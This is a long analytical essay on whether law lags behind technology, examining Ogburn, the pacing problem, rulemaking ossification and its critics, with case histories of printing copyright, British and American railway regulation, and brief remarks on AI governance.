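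Ogburn's best-dated example is compensation for industrial accidents. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. The worker generally lost if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the court held that he had accepted the risk by taking the job. These rules were tolerable when people worked with hand tools in small shops. Powered machinery made serious injuries common, and often nobody could say whose fault they were. Ogburn dates the new conditions in the United States to about 1870 and the laws that made employers pay regardless of fault to about 1910, a lag of about forty years.

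The example fits the definition of a durable settlement fairly well. Historians usually count Wisconsin's Act of 1911 as the first comprehensive state law to last, since New York's highest court had struck down that state's compulsory scheme a few weeks earlier. That gives a lag of 41 years from 1870, which is Ogburn's estimate of when accidents had become numerous enough to require a different law, not the date of an invention or its first commercial use. New England had powered mills decades before that. His starting date therefore depends on a judgement about need, and it gives a shorter lag than counting from the first factories would. Germany passed its accident insurance law in 1884 and Britain its compensation Act in 1897, so American courts and politics, rather than machinery, caused a good part of the American delay.

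Ogburn expected lags to accumulate because material culture grows faster as it gets larger. Inventors combine things that already exist, so a larger stock of inventions allows more combinations, and societies seldom lose a useful device once they have it. Law and custom don't speed up in the same way, because a new rule often replaces an old one without making the next rule any easier to devise, and people with an interest in the old rule defend it.

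Lags can pile up even if each of them gets shorter. When technologies arrive and settle at a steady rate,

number unsettled at one time = arrivals per year × average settlement lag

Suppose a technology that needs new law appears every ten years, and each takes 40 years to settle. Four are then unsettled at any one time. If one appears every two years and the lag falls to 20 years, the number rises to ten. Legislators might well feel that things had got worse, even though a historian who measured only the lags would report an improvement.

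### Marchant and the pacing problem

Ogburn's argument required only that technical change accelerate. Legal scholars writing about the pacing problem usually add that lawmaking has slowed down. The standard statement is in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), where Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that technology is developing at an accelerating pace and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react over recent decades. If both are true, regulators will apply outdated rules to some technologies and have no rules for others.

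To support the premise about technology, Marchant cites exponential growth in computing power, biological knowledge, DNA sequencing and the resolution of brain scans, among other series. Whether this amounts to acceleration depends on the unit. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a 20-year lag spans about ten doublings whether it begins in 1970 or 1990. Measured in doublings, the technology moves at a constant speed and the speed-up factor stays at 1. But the second 20 years add about a thousand times as many transistors per chip as the first. Lawmakers have no obvious reason to care about either count, since a modest improvement in a camera may raise more new legal questions than a doubling of the transistors on a chip.

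Marchant's example of law failing to keep up is a clean-air statute. Congress tied the statute's requirements to a particular ozone standard, even though the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update its standards periodically. Once the agency changed the standard, enforcing the original requirements as written would have been absurd. This was a clear failure, but the drafters could have foreseen it from the text of their own Act, and a faster legislature might have made the same mistake.

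His remedies include quicker rulemaking, compulsory periodic reviews, rules stated as broad principles, and sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Some of these would make lags harder to measure. A law that expired after ten years and was replaced by a quite different one would fail the 25-year test, even if it had worked well throughout.

Andrew Askland, who wrote the book's introduction, considers whether lawmakers could wait until a technology is close to use. He answers that people may by then have connected it to so many other systems that changing course is very costly. In the foreword, the philosopher Peter French warns that the lag, if allowed to increase, "will grow exponentially" until law and ethics are irrelevant. He gives no measurement, and nothing in the earlier argument implies exponential growth. If lawmaking never sped up,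 it would fall behind at whatever rate technology advanced.

### Has lawmaking slowed down?

The ossification thesis holds that American agencies have slowed. Thomas McGarity made it prominent in *Some Thoughts on Deossifying the Rulemaking Process* (1992). Since 1946, an agency has normally had to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final decision before making a binding rule. From the 1970s, judges examined those explanations more closely, and presidents and Congress required further analyses of costs and other effects. McGarity argued that agencies now spent years preparing each rule to withstand a possible lawsuit. Many avoided the process by issuing informal guidance, or left old rules alone because revising them was too much trouble.

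Some agencies are slow. In a 2012 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 major workplace safety standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had issued since 1981. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years, and the slowest took about as long as Britain took to settle aviation. But the average rose from the 1980s to the 1990s and then fell somewhat in the 2000s, so the record doesn't show a steady slowdown.

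Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the thesis on much larger samples in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010). They used federal records from the 1980s to the 2000s to compare rules that had to go through additional procedures with rules that did not. If the thesis were right, the additional procedures should have been associated with fewer rules and slower completion. In general they were not. Some were even associated with faster completion, although this effect weakened over time. A possible explanation is that agencies prepare more thoroughly when they know others will check their work.

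That study began after most of the new procedures were in place, so it couldn't compare the periods before and after them. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) made that comparison, using thousands of regulations that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. Yackee and Yackee looked at how many rules the department produced and how quickly it finished them, and judged the evidence that ossification was serious or widespread to be mixed and relatively weak.

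Richard Pierce, a law professor who had written in support of the thesis, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that the Interior Department issues few of the large, contested rules to which the thesis applies, and that much of the delay occurs before an agency publishes a proposal. Both points have force. A count that starts with the published proposal misses years of preparatory work, as well as the rules that an agency decided were not worth attempting. Rules for a new technology are also likely to be among the contested ones. So the typical American rule has probably not become much slower to make, but rules for new technologies may have.

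The European Union shows a similar pattern. According to the European Parliament's reports on its own legislative work, laws that needed the agreement of both Parliament and national governments took an average of around 20 months from the Commission's proposal in each of the three parliamentary terms between 1999 and 2014. Over the same period, the average for laws agreed at first reading, the earliest stage, rose from about a year to about a year and a half, because negotiators had begun to settle difficult laws at that stage that would previously have gone to a second or third reading. The share of laws agreed at first reading rose from under a third to more than four-fifths.

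These figures measure only the last part of the settlement lag, the time from a proposal to a law, and omit the years before anyone proposes anything. In American aviation, the last attempt at a law took eight months at the end of a 23-year lag, so even a large change in the speed of procedure would have made little difference to the total. The figures are evidence against the claim that lawmaking in general has slowed, but they provide no evidence that it has sped up.

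### How the gap can widen while lags shrink

The pacing argument does not depend on a slowdown in lawmaking, because the lag relative to technical change can grow even when lawmaking gets faster. If a later legislature settled a matter like workers' compensation in 15 years instead of Ogburn's 40, while technology moved four times as fast, the relative lag would rise from 40 years to 60, measured at the earlier pace of technical change.

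People who cite falling lags and people who cite rising transistor counts may therefore agree on every fact but worry about different things. The calendar lag mattered to a worker who lost a hand in 1890, because each year without a compensation law meant another year of uncompensated injuries. Faster technical change would have mattered to him only if it made the machines more dangerous or put more people to work on them. The relative lag matters more to whether a law still fits the technology by the time it passes. A statute that took three years to draft may still suit an aeroplane that has barely changed, but be useless for software that its makers have rebuilt twice.

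The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes a version of the widening-gap claim about general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because the systems change quickly while evidence about their risks, and about which safeguards work, emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

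On this view, much of the delay comes from recognition rather than from disputes over powers like those that held back American aviation law. The evidence dilemma would remain even if nobody disagreed and parliaments could legislate in a week, because officials would still not know what to put in the law. It arises whenever developers release a new system before researchers have finished studying the previous one, regardless of any trend since the railways.

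## The view that there is no single lag to measure

Some lawyers and historians don't accept that there is a lag to measure, an assumption shared by people who think the lag is shrinking and people who think it is growing. Saying that law lagged behind aviation by 23 years implies that little or no law applied to aviation at first, that aviation began on a particular date, and that a settlement was due before it came. If any of these assumptions is false, 23 years may still separate two events, but they don't show that the law was late.

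### Law that was there already

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who said he could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, retells the story to argue that old law often deals with a new device without trouble.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, goes much further in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that the general law of injury, contract, property and crime is as ready for today's inventions as it was for earlier ones. On this view, courts can apply defamation law to a chatbot's false statements about a person, and consumer protection law to a website designed to trick its users. The lawyer Elizabeth Renieris made a similar argument in Marketplace's *The complications of regulating AI* (2023). She said AI comes down to people,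 companies and data, all of which the law already regulates.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, also denies that technologies begin without law, but her reason is that law helps to create them. In *Making Order*, Jasanoff (2007) describes law as an "envelope of social order" in which new objects acquire their meaning, and treats the "law lag" as a story that lawyers themselves are keen to repeat. Her best example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. Chief Justice Burger wrote that judges could no more deter scientists from exploring the unknown than King Canute could command the tides. Yet by allowing the patent, the court recognised a new type of commodity and encouraged people to invest in it. Ten years later, California's highest court ruled that patients have no property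 rights in cells that doctors have removed from them, which let researchers keep the profits. Jasanoff still rejects the idea that law inevitably lags, as Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026) reported after her lectures there in November 2025.

Nuclear energy, which began in the United States as a secret government programme, fits her account even better than biotechnology does. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm extend her account to AI in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023). Governments have published strategies to promote AI since at least 2017, Britain offers tax breaks to companies working on it, and in 2023 America's National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new research institutes.

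These examples are good evidence against the idea that new technologies start out with no law. But they mostly concern ownership and subsidy, and the law on those subjects can arrive decades before the law on harm. For example, the ruling in *Chakrabarty* established that a company could own an engineered bacterium, but didn't require anyone to test the bacterium before releasing it outdoors.

### Technologies without a birthday

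In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton objects to the usual timelines, which date technologies from their invention or first use: flight in 1903, nuclear power in 1945, the contraceptive pill in 1955, the internet in 1965. A technology's heaviest use generally comes decades later. Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, even as a share of all power, and Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s. Had Britain passed a boiler law in 1850, it would have come about 80 years after James Watt's patent but before most of the boilers it governed were built.

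Some technologies begin more than once. In the early twentieth century, electric cars were the dominant kind in Chicago, and between 1907 and 1918 they made up about a fifth of Berlin's motor taxis. Petrol cars then displaced them. Fink and colleagues count electric cars from a 1973 prototype, which came more than half a century after those taxis.

Other technologies have no clear boundary. Edgerton asks whether "electricity" means lighting and traction or also includes the telegraph, radio and computers. A lag measured from the telegraph starts around 1840, while one measured from public lighting from power stations starts around 1880. The choice of definition therefore changes the lag by about forty years, regardless of when legislators acted.

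He also notes that people in the nineteenth century already commonly said that inventors were ahead of their time and society could not keep up. If people have made the same complaint for well over a century, its popularity today is not evidence that the gap has grown.

Edgerton doesn't apply any of this to law, but Kolacz and Quintavalla come close in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation* (2018). One of their cases is the drainage windmill, which the Dutch used from the fifteenth century to lift water off farmland into a storage basin. A single mill harmed nobody, but many together could overfill the basin and flood the surrounding farms. In 1444 the water authority of Delfland made this worse by ordering the mills to run whenever there was enough wind. The regional authorities later enlarged the sluices and began to require permits, and in 1562 Delfland fixed the basin's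 water level by decree. That decree addressed a problem caused by the number of mills, so we can learn very little from the date of the first windmill about whether the authorities were slow.

Kolacz and Quintavalla conclude from the cases of windmills, money and data storage that new rules come after a technology is widely used, and only where existing law is inadequate. However, they deliberately left out laws passed out of fear while a technology is still new, so their method guarantees part of that result. Britain's aviation Act of 1911, which Parliament passed when hardly anyone flew, would not fit their pattern.

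### Several legal problems for each technology

Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, warns against treating law and technology as two things in a race, each at a measurable stage of progress. She still sees some insight in the metaphor, because new technologies do cause legal problems, which she sorts into four kinds.

A new form of conduct may need a new law to ban, limit or encourage it. Existing law may be uncertain, as when a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos and it was unclear whether the law should treat the embryos as children or as property. An old rule may cover too much or too little. A ban on vehicles in a park, for instance, would exclude a silent car that bounces harmlessly off people, yet allow a noisy one that hovers overhead. A rule may also become obsolete because the facts that justified it have changed.

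The table gives start and end dates for some of these problems. The end events come from Bennett Moses, except for the Act of 2008. Several of the start events could have been chosen differently.

| Legal problem in the United States | Opening event | Closing event | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways could omit safety brakes and escape liability to injured workers | Westinghouse patents an air brake, 1869 | Safety Appliance Act, 1893 | 24 |
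| Litigants might not have to hand over computer data | First American commercial computers, 1951 | New federal court rule, 1970 | 19 |
| Employers could reject people for genetic risks | Disabilities Act leaves the matter unclear, 1990 | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, 2008 | 18 |
| California husbands could not use blood tests to deny paternity | Blood tests enter paternity suits, 1930s | State law amended, 1980 | 41–50 |
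| Exclusive radio frequencies rest on an outdated reason | Techniques for sharing frequencies, 1940s | Still open in 2007 | at least 58 |

Computers appear in the table only once, but they also raised questions about evidence, tax, theft and copyright, each with its own dates. There is no reason to expect those dates to coincide. A need for a special law can arise as soon as people start using a device. Uncertainty becomes pressing when two people have a dispute, and a single judgment can end that uncertainty. In the Tennessee case, the trial judge treated the embryos as children in 1989, an appeals court gave the couple joint control, and in 1992 the state's highest court held that embryos were neither persons nor property. The courts had answered the question within three years, though only for Tennessee, and a study that counted only statutes would have missed their answer.

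Obsolescence tends to come last, and an unrelated invention may cause it. Some American legislatures once protected cattle drovers by letting farmers claim damages for trampled crops only if they had built a proper fence. Then barbed wire made it cheap to fence enormous tracts, and the laws meant to keep the range open no longer did.

This is a problem for the 25-year test of a durable settlement, since a rule can pass the test just because nobody has got round to replacing it. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, the only way to stop stations from interfering with one another was to give them separate frequencies. Engineers have since found ways to share frequencies, so the main reason for exclusive rights has weakened, but the rights have mostly remained.

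### Whether a settlement was due

It may be better not to pass a new statute even when a technology has a clear starting date and raises an obvious legal problem. Dickinson finds the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation in responses to the printing press, the elevator and ChatGPT. He argues that legislators can't know how a technology will develop, so they write rules for its current form. Large companies have the most influence over those rules and can use them to keep out smaller rivals, and agencies then find the rules hard to revise. He accepts that new law is sometimes sensible, but wants it to be rare, modest and general. If he is right, a lag may be short because legislators panicked, or long because they sensibly waited.

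The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 supports him. Congress wanted to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, but wrote the Act around digital tape, so it did nothing about the far greater volume of copying that soon took place online. Courts did better with computer printouts. The old rules of evidence would have excluded printouts because they were not original records, but many judges adapted the rules.

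Railway brakes are a strong counterexample, because the common law was the problem. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that a railway worker had accepted the risks of the job, partly because it thought the workers were best placed to keep one another safe. That reasoning no longer held once there was safety equipment that only the employer could install. Only about one in six new freight cars in the United States in 1890 had train brakes (16,287 of 94,787). The railways had little reason to fit more until Congress stopped them from arguing that workers had accepted the risk when the equipment was missing.

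Dickinson's claim that agencies can't keep rules up to date also relies on McGarity's ossification thesis, for which the evidence is mixed. And early statutes don't always become outdated. Britain's Air Navigation Act of 1920 lasted until 1949.

Dickinson's preference for general rules also has a drawback, which Bennett Moses illustrates with car brakes. A law that requires one type of brake excludes better types. A law that sets a maximum stopping distance avoids that problem, but puts a car that prevents collisions in some other way at a disadvantage. Only a duty to preserve human life would suit every future car, and manufacturers could not tell from it what to build. Dickinson would leave judges to work out the details case by case, so people would have to be injured, and sue, before the details existed.

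Injured people must also be able to prove who was at fault. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Leimeister and colleagues (2025) argue that general principles are not enough for AI because it is opaque, acts autonomously and creates risks for whole systems. Their argument seems strongest where an injured person can't show what caused the harm, as in the factory accidents Ogburn described.

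Jasanoff's worry is almost the opposite of Dickinson's. She suspects that when a settlement is missing, someone may have worked to prevent it. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), which she wrote with Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha for Issues in Science and Technology, discusses the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering. They concentrated on keeping dangerous organisms inside the laboratory and left ethics, biosecurity and deliberate release off the agenda. Many American scientists sought to avoid legislation by showing that they could regulate themselves, and they succeeded. The Reagan administration later applied existing laws to the products of genetic engineering, much as Dickinson would advise. Activists had to sue to make officials comply with those laws when approving genetically modified crops.

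Describing this as law failing to keep up would hide the fact that people had argued for keeping Congress out. Jasanoff makes the point more generally in a Mother Jones interview, *Technological Innovation Doesn’t Have to Make Us Less Human*, where she says that people who think technology determines its own future become less careful about its harms. Doezema and Frahm say more bluntly that talk of a lag prevents the needed discussion of AI governance, because it lets governments that spent years promoting AI act as if it had taken them by surprise.

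A government may fund a technology for years and still be surprised by the results. Complaints about missing laws can lead to legislation. In 1891 President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that consistent use of air brakes and automatic couplers would greatly reduce the "fearful death rate" among railway workers, and Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act two years later.

### What can still be measured

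These objections don't prevent anyone from measuring the time between two events. American aviators were subject to the law during the 23 years before the Air Commerce Act, since the families of dead passengers could sue for negligence. But no federal official could stop an incompetent pilot from taking passengers up, and 23 years is a correct measure of how long that lasted.

Existing law is also not always enough. In 1995 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said that the Americans with Disabilities Act already protected people with a genetic risk of disease. The Supreme Court later read the Act as covering only present disabilities, which left most people at genetic risk without a clear remedy until Congress acted in 2008.

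The critics do rule out statements such as "railway law lagged by sixty years", which nobody can check. A usable claim has to name the legal problem, the country and the two events between which the lag is measured. For example, American railways could escape liability for injuries caused by missing brakes until 24 years after Westinghouse patented his air brake. A critic can reply that the brake didn't work well on long freight trains until about 1887, which would cut the interval to six years. A comparison between technologies also has to use the same kind of legal problem for each. If a copyright law for books took longer than a licensing law for pilots, that alone wouldn't show that legislatures had become quicker.

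## Print, railways and electricity

The lag for printing, counted from about 1450, was 19, 107 or 260 years, depending on the legal problem considered. Venice granted a monopoly to a single printer in 1469, a charter put English printing under a London guild in 1557, and the Statute of Anne, the first copyright statute, came in 1710. The figures for railways and electricity vary as widely, for much the same reason.

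### Printing in Venice and England

The starting date for printing can only be approximate. German craftsmen began experimenting with movable metal type in the late 1440s, according to Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*, and Johannes Gutenberg was printing his first volumes in Mainz by 1448. The craft reached Italy in the mid-1460s. Literary Print Culture's *The Stationers' Company* dates its arrival in England to 1476, so a measure of how quickly English institutions responded could fairly subtract 26 years from the lag.

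In September 1469 the Venetian government gave Johannes of Speyer, a printer from Mainz, the sole right to print in Venice and its territories for five years. This is the earliest known printing privilege from any European government, but it doesn't show that the Venetians saw a need for new law. They had been granting monopolies to immigrants with useful skills since the fourteenth century, and Kostylo thinks the councillors treated this request like the others, without foreseeing what the press would do.

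The monopoly lasted only a few months, because Johannes died and the government did not renew it for his brother. Its early end probably helped Venice. In 1470 about a dozen new printers opened elsewhere in Italy and only two in Venice, but by 1480 at least fifty had worked in the city. Kostylo argues that Venice could never have become Europe's fastest-growing centre of publishing if the monopoly had run its full term. The 19-year figure therefore measures the lag to a first rule, which did not bring a settlement.

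Venice granted no further printing privileges for seventeen years, and nobody had much need of them until printers began producing too many books. By 1473 people were complaining that books flooded the city, and printers were ruining one another with rival editions of the same classics. Printers began to ask for a narrower protection, the exclusive right to print a particular book. The government granted it regularly from the early 1490s, at least 254 times by 1526. A decree of 1517 cancelled the existing monopolies and reserved future ones for new works. Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive of documents and commentaries, describes it as the city's first public legislation on the printing trade. It came 48 years after printing began in Venice and 44 years after the first complaints about the glut.

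In England the first arrangement that clearly lasted was the charter of 1557. Henry VIII had already forbidden unlicensed printing by proclamation in 1538 (Deazley, *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*, 2008). In 1542 the Stationers, a London guild of booksellers and bookbinders older than the press, unsuccessfully asked him for a charter. Queen Mary granted it fifteen years later. From then on, only members of the Stationers' Company and holders of a royal licence could print in England. Members had to get the wardens' permission for each title and enter it in the Company's register, which gave them the sole right to print it for ever. Authors could not hold this right because they were not members.

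Elizabeth I confirmed the charter in 1559, and the Company still controlled English printing in 1582, so the arrangement passes the 25-year test. It lasted more than a century longer than the test requires. The lag is 107 years counted from 1450, or 81 counted from the arrival of printing in England.

Historians disagree about whether Mary created the Company's monopoly to censor the press. Some infer that she did from the charter's preamble, which complains of seditious and heretical books. *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008) gives several reasons for doubting this. A year after the charter, Mary was still issuing proclamations against heretical books. Elizabeth confirmed the charter almost word for word, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, while she was restoring Protestantism. Of some 1,600 titles that the Company registered between 1557 and 1571,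 only about fifty had a recorded licence from the authorities. When Elizabeth wanted to suppress a book, she usually relied on a treason statute or a proclamation, and eleven of each on the subject date from her reign. The charter had settled who could print and who owned the right to a text, but it did little to settle what people could print.

That question stayed open for much longer. In 1637 the court of Star Chamber banned the printing of any work not first entered in the register, according to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (2008). Parliament abolished the court in 1641, which left English printing briefly unregulated, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Parliament then issued its own controls, but they had no legal force after the monarchy returned in 1660. Charles II told the Commons in 1662 that the liberty of the press had helped cause the civil war,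 and the Licensing Act became law nine days later. The Act required a licence before publication and confirmed the rights of everyone on the Company's register.

The Licensing Act shows a weakness in the 25-year test. Parliament passed it for two years, renewed it until 1679, let it lapse, revived it in 1685 and let it lapse for good in 1695. Read literally, the test is met because the Act was in force in 1687, but it is hard to call the arrangement settled when it had lapsed for six of the 25 years and would end whenever Parliament failed to renew it.

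The Act lapsed for good mainly because of commercial objections. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) traces many of these to the philosopher John Locke, who complained to his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, that the Company's monopoly over classical authors made scholarly books expensive and badly printed. In 1695 the Commons left the Act off a list of laws to renew. The Lords put it back, but gave way after Clarke brought them the Commons' objections.

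Over the next ten years politicians made at least thirteen attempts to restore some control of the press, but only one succeeded, a law against blasphemy (Deazley, *Commentary on Defoe's Essay on the Regulation of the Press 1704*, 2008). Both parties had discovered how useful an uncensored press could be, and judges had declared that they could still punish seditious libel after publication. Because Parliament could not agree on an alternative, the English settlement on content dates from 1695, 245 years after Gutenberg.

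The booksellers had lost their legal protection against rival editions at the same time. At first they asked for it back as part of a new licensing law. In 1704 the writer Daniel Defoe offered a better argument, that piracy discouraged learned people from writing. The booksellers adopted it, and Parliament passed the Statute of Anne on 5 April 1710, less than four months after their last petition. As in American aviation, nearly all the delay came before the final attempt.

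The booksellers did not get quite what they wanted. The bill began as a measure to secure existing property without limit of time (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710*), but the Act gave books already in print only 21 years of protection. New books got 14 years, with another 14 if the author was still alive. Anyone, including the author, could now own the rights to a book. The drafting was careless, and a clause meant to help people whose books the Stationers' Company's clerk refused to register was worded so that it gave the remedy to the clerk.

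More seriously, Parliament had not made clear whether authors and booksellers also had a permanent right under the common law. Booksellers argued that they did, until the House of Lords ruled against them in 1774 in *Donaldson v. Becket*, its first decision on copyright, according to Deazley's commentary (2008). The better date for the settlement is still 1710, because the limited statutory term dates from then and Parliament kept it, with changes, until it replaced the Act in 1842. Someone who thinks the length of protection is the central issue could choose 1774 instead, 324 years after Gutenberg.

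For most of the period after 1557, England had a settled arrangement for the press that suited both the Crown and the Stationers. Authors and readers lost by it but had little say. The second lag is so long largely because this first settlement worked well for those who controlled it, not because lawmakers spent 260 years trying to catch up with the press.

### Railway safety in Britain

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened on 15 September 1830, is the usual starting point for modern railways. Steam locomotives hauled all its regular trains, which ran to a timetable between two large cities. The Stockton and Darlington line had opened in 1825, but horses still pulled most of its passengers. Richard Trevithick had run a steam locomotive on rails in 1804. Counting from 1825 or 1804 instead would add five or 26 years to every British lag given below.

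Both lines operated under law, because a company needed its own Act of Parliament before it could take its track across public roads or force landowners to sell. The Liverpool and Manchester company obtained its Act in 1826, so the lag is minus four years if a law for one railway counts as a first rule. The first general rule was an Act of 1838 that required railways to carry the mail.

The danger was clear from the opening day, when the locomotive *Rocket* ran over and killed William Huskisson, a member of Parliament and former President of the Board of Trade. Yet Parliament took ten years to create a safety inspectorate, and it acted partly because of a commercial complaint. *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003) reports that in 1839 traders petitioned the Commons about monopolistic practices on the London and Birmingham line. Parliament had expected railways to work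 like canals, with anyone who paid a toll free to run a train. The committee that investigated found this impossible, because a rival had no water for its engines and nowhere to pick up passengers. It also thought that safety required a single management for each line, even though this would give the company a complete monopoly, and it concluded that such companies needed supervision.

The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required companies to give the Board of Trade a month's notice before opening a line and to report accidents that caused injury. It also let the Board send inspectors, who could not have been railway directors within the previous year. The Board's new Railway Department consisted of a statistician, an engineer and a lawyer. The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* let the Board postpone the opening of an unsafe line and gave companies 48 hours to report serious accidents.

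This arrangement lasted, although ministers kept moving the office. It became a Railway Board in 1844 and an independent commission in 1846, then returned to the Board of Trade in 1851 to save money. Government officials inspected new lines and investigated accidents throughout these changes, and were still doing so in 1865. If we count American aviation law as settled in 1926 despite later reorganisations, we should also count British railway inspection as settled in 1840, after a lag of ten years.

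Inspectors had little power over a railway once it was open. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* expressly barred them from interfering in a company's affairs. For years they recommended the block system, which keeps two trains from occupying the same stretch of track, and continuous brakes, which work on every carriage. Many companies adopted both voluntarily, but others put them off because of the cost.

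On 12 June 1889 an excursion train full of Sunday-school children stalled on a hill outside Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could take the front ones ahead. The rear carriages' brakes did not come on automatically, and they rolled back into the train behind. About eighty people died. Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* on 30 August, 79 days later. It allowed the Board of Trade to order companies to install the block system, continuous brakes, and interlocking between signals and points, which prevented a signalman from signalling a train onto a conflicting route.

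Counted from 1830, that took 59 years, but automatic brakes did not exist in 1830. George Westinghouse introduced his automatic air brake in 1872, and counting from then makes the lag about 17 years, roughly the same as for British aviation. The disaster prompted Parliament to act, and it could act quickly because inspectors had already identified the equipment that railways needed and many companies had shown that it worked.

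### Why prices took longer than safety

In May 1836 James Morrison, a wealthy draper and member of Parliament, told the Commons that the first company to build a railway between two towns would take the best route. It could cut its fares whenever a rival appeared and raise them again once the rival had gone. He also objected that Parliament was fixing maximum tolls for a technology still at an early stage. If better engines cut the cost of a journey to a quarter of its previous level, passengers would get none of the benefit. Morrison wanted every railway Act to let Parliament revise the charges periodically, as it already did for turnpike roads every 21 years. The Commons did not adopt his proposal, which is close to the compulsory reviews that Marchant recommends for new technologies today.

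William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, took up the idea in 1844. Companies were asking Parliament that year to approve enough new track to extend the country's 2,000 miles of railway by half. Under the *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, the Treasury could cut the charges of a new railway that earned 10 percent or more on its capital, or buy the railway outright. It had to wait 21 years from the January after Parliament authorised the line, so it could not use either power before 1866.

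The terms were also generous to the companies. Suppose shareholders had put £1 million into a line that earned 10 percent, or £100,000 a year. To buy it, the Treasury had to pay 25 times the annual profit, or £2.5 million. If it cut the fares instead, it had to guarantee the shareholders their 10 percent for as long as the lower fares applied. In either case Parliament first had to pass another Act to provide the money. The 1844 Act explicitly left future legislators to decide whether to revise fares or buy lines, and in that sense it did not attempt a settlement.

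No government ever used these powers. By 1865 railways were earning about 4 percent, too little for the Treasury to intervene in fares. A royal commission considered nationalisation and reported in 1867 that it could not be done under the 1844 Act. The Act did not cover the older parts of many lines, and the companies had kept their accounts so differently that nobody could compare their profits. Parliament was partly to blame. The original bill of 1840 would have let officials inspect the companies' books, but members objected, and the final Act required figures only for traffic, charges and accidents.

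Bailey gives two main reasons why price control failed. First, many politicians regarded a railway's Act as a contract and thought it unjust to change the terms after shareholders had invested. Sir Robert Peel, the Prime Minister, partly shared this view and preferred to control companies with the threat of competition. Second, the railways had powerful supporters in Parliament, where many members were railway directors. Gladstone's father held railway shares.

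Bailey adds that the scheme might have worked if Parliament had passed it twenty years earlier, before anyone had laid a mile of track. This is less convincing, because the Act covered new lines and most of the network was still to come. *railway.com* (Miller, 2003) puts the network's eventual length at about 20,000 miles, roughly nine-tenths of it built after 1844. The older lines included some of the best routes, which mattered, but shareholders in the later ones had invested knowing that the state might buy them out or cut their fares. Gladstone's difficulty was that he didn't have enough votes for a stronger Act.

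Safety was easier to settle than fares because inspection threatened the companies much less. An inspector's visit cost little and might reassure nervous passengers, while fare cuts came out of shareholders' dividends. Accidents also became public knowledge within days, whereas outsiders needed to see the accounts to judge whether profits were excessive.

One price rule did last, from 1844 until Parliament replaced it in 1883. The 1844 Act required most passenger companies to run at least one cheap train in each direction every weekday, in covered carriages, at no less than 12 miles an hour and no more than a penny a mile. The cheapest fare was therefore settled 14 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, though the companies' other charges were not. The reformer Edwin Chadwick later found that English third-class passengers paid an average of 0.87 pence a mile, against 0.84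 in France, while first-class passengers paid 2.01 pence against 1.55. The penny limit may have helped keep third-class fares close to French ones, though railways also cost much more to build in England, apparently in part because land was more expensive.

Miller, writing for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, doubts that tighter regulation would have served the public better. By 1870 Britain had more railway per square mile and per person than France, and its taxpayers had not paid for it. If he is right, the long delay over prices did less harm than its length suggests. But the traders of 1839 were complaining about prices in towns with only one railway, and a dense network doesn't prove that those prices were fair.

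Traders finally got general regulation of freight charges through an Act of 1888, which made the companies submit revised maximum charges to the Board of Trade for Parliament's approval. The new limits took effect in 1893. Many companies promptly raised their rates to the maximum, and in 1894 Parliament made them justify any increase. The limits were still in force in 1913, so 1888 meets the 25-year test and the lag is 58 years.

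### American railways

American railways also began regular passenger services in 1830, but the states, rather than a national legislature, chartered most companies, and at first they were eager to attract them. Some states acted on safety early. Connecticut appointed railway commissioners in 1853, soon after a train ran through an open drawbridge at Norwalk and killed 46 people. Massachusetts created an influential commission in 1869, though it could only investigate and advise.

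Western states went further. Illinois wrote railway regulation into its constitution of 1870 and soon created a commission with powers over rates. *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* examines who supported the change, and particularly whether people in districts without a railway opposed regulation because they feared it would discourage one from coming. Such a fear would help explain the timing, since a town has much less reason to worry about offending railway investors once it has its line. Wisconsin passed a strict rate law in 1874 and repealed it two years later.

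In 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the states' power to regulate railway rates. In October 1886, in a case about the Wabash railway, it ruled that a state could not regulate the price of a journey that crossed its borders. Most long-distance freight crossed state borders, so the ruling left nobody with authority over its price. President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act less than four months later, on 4 February 1887.

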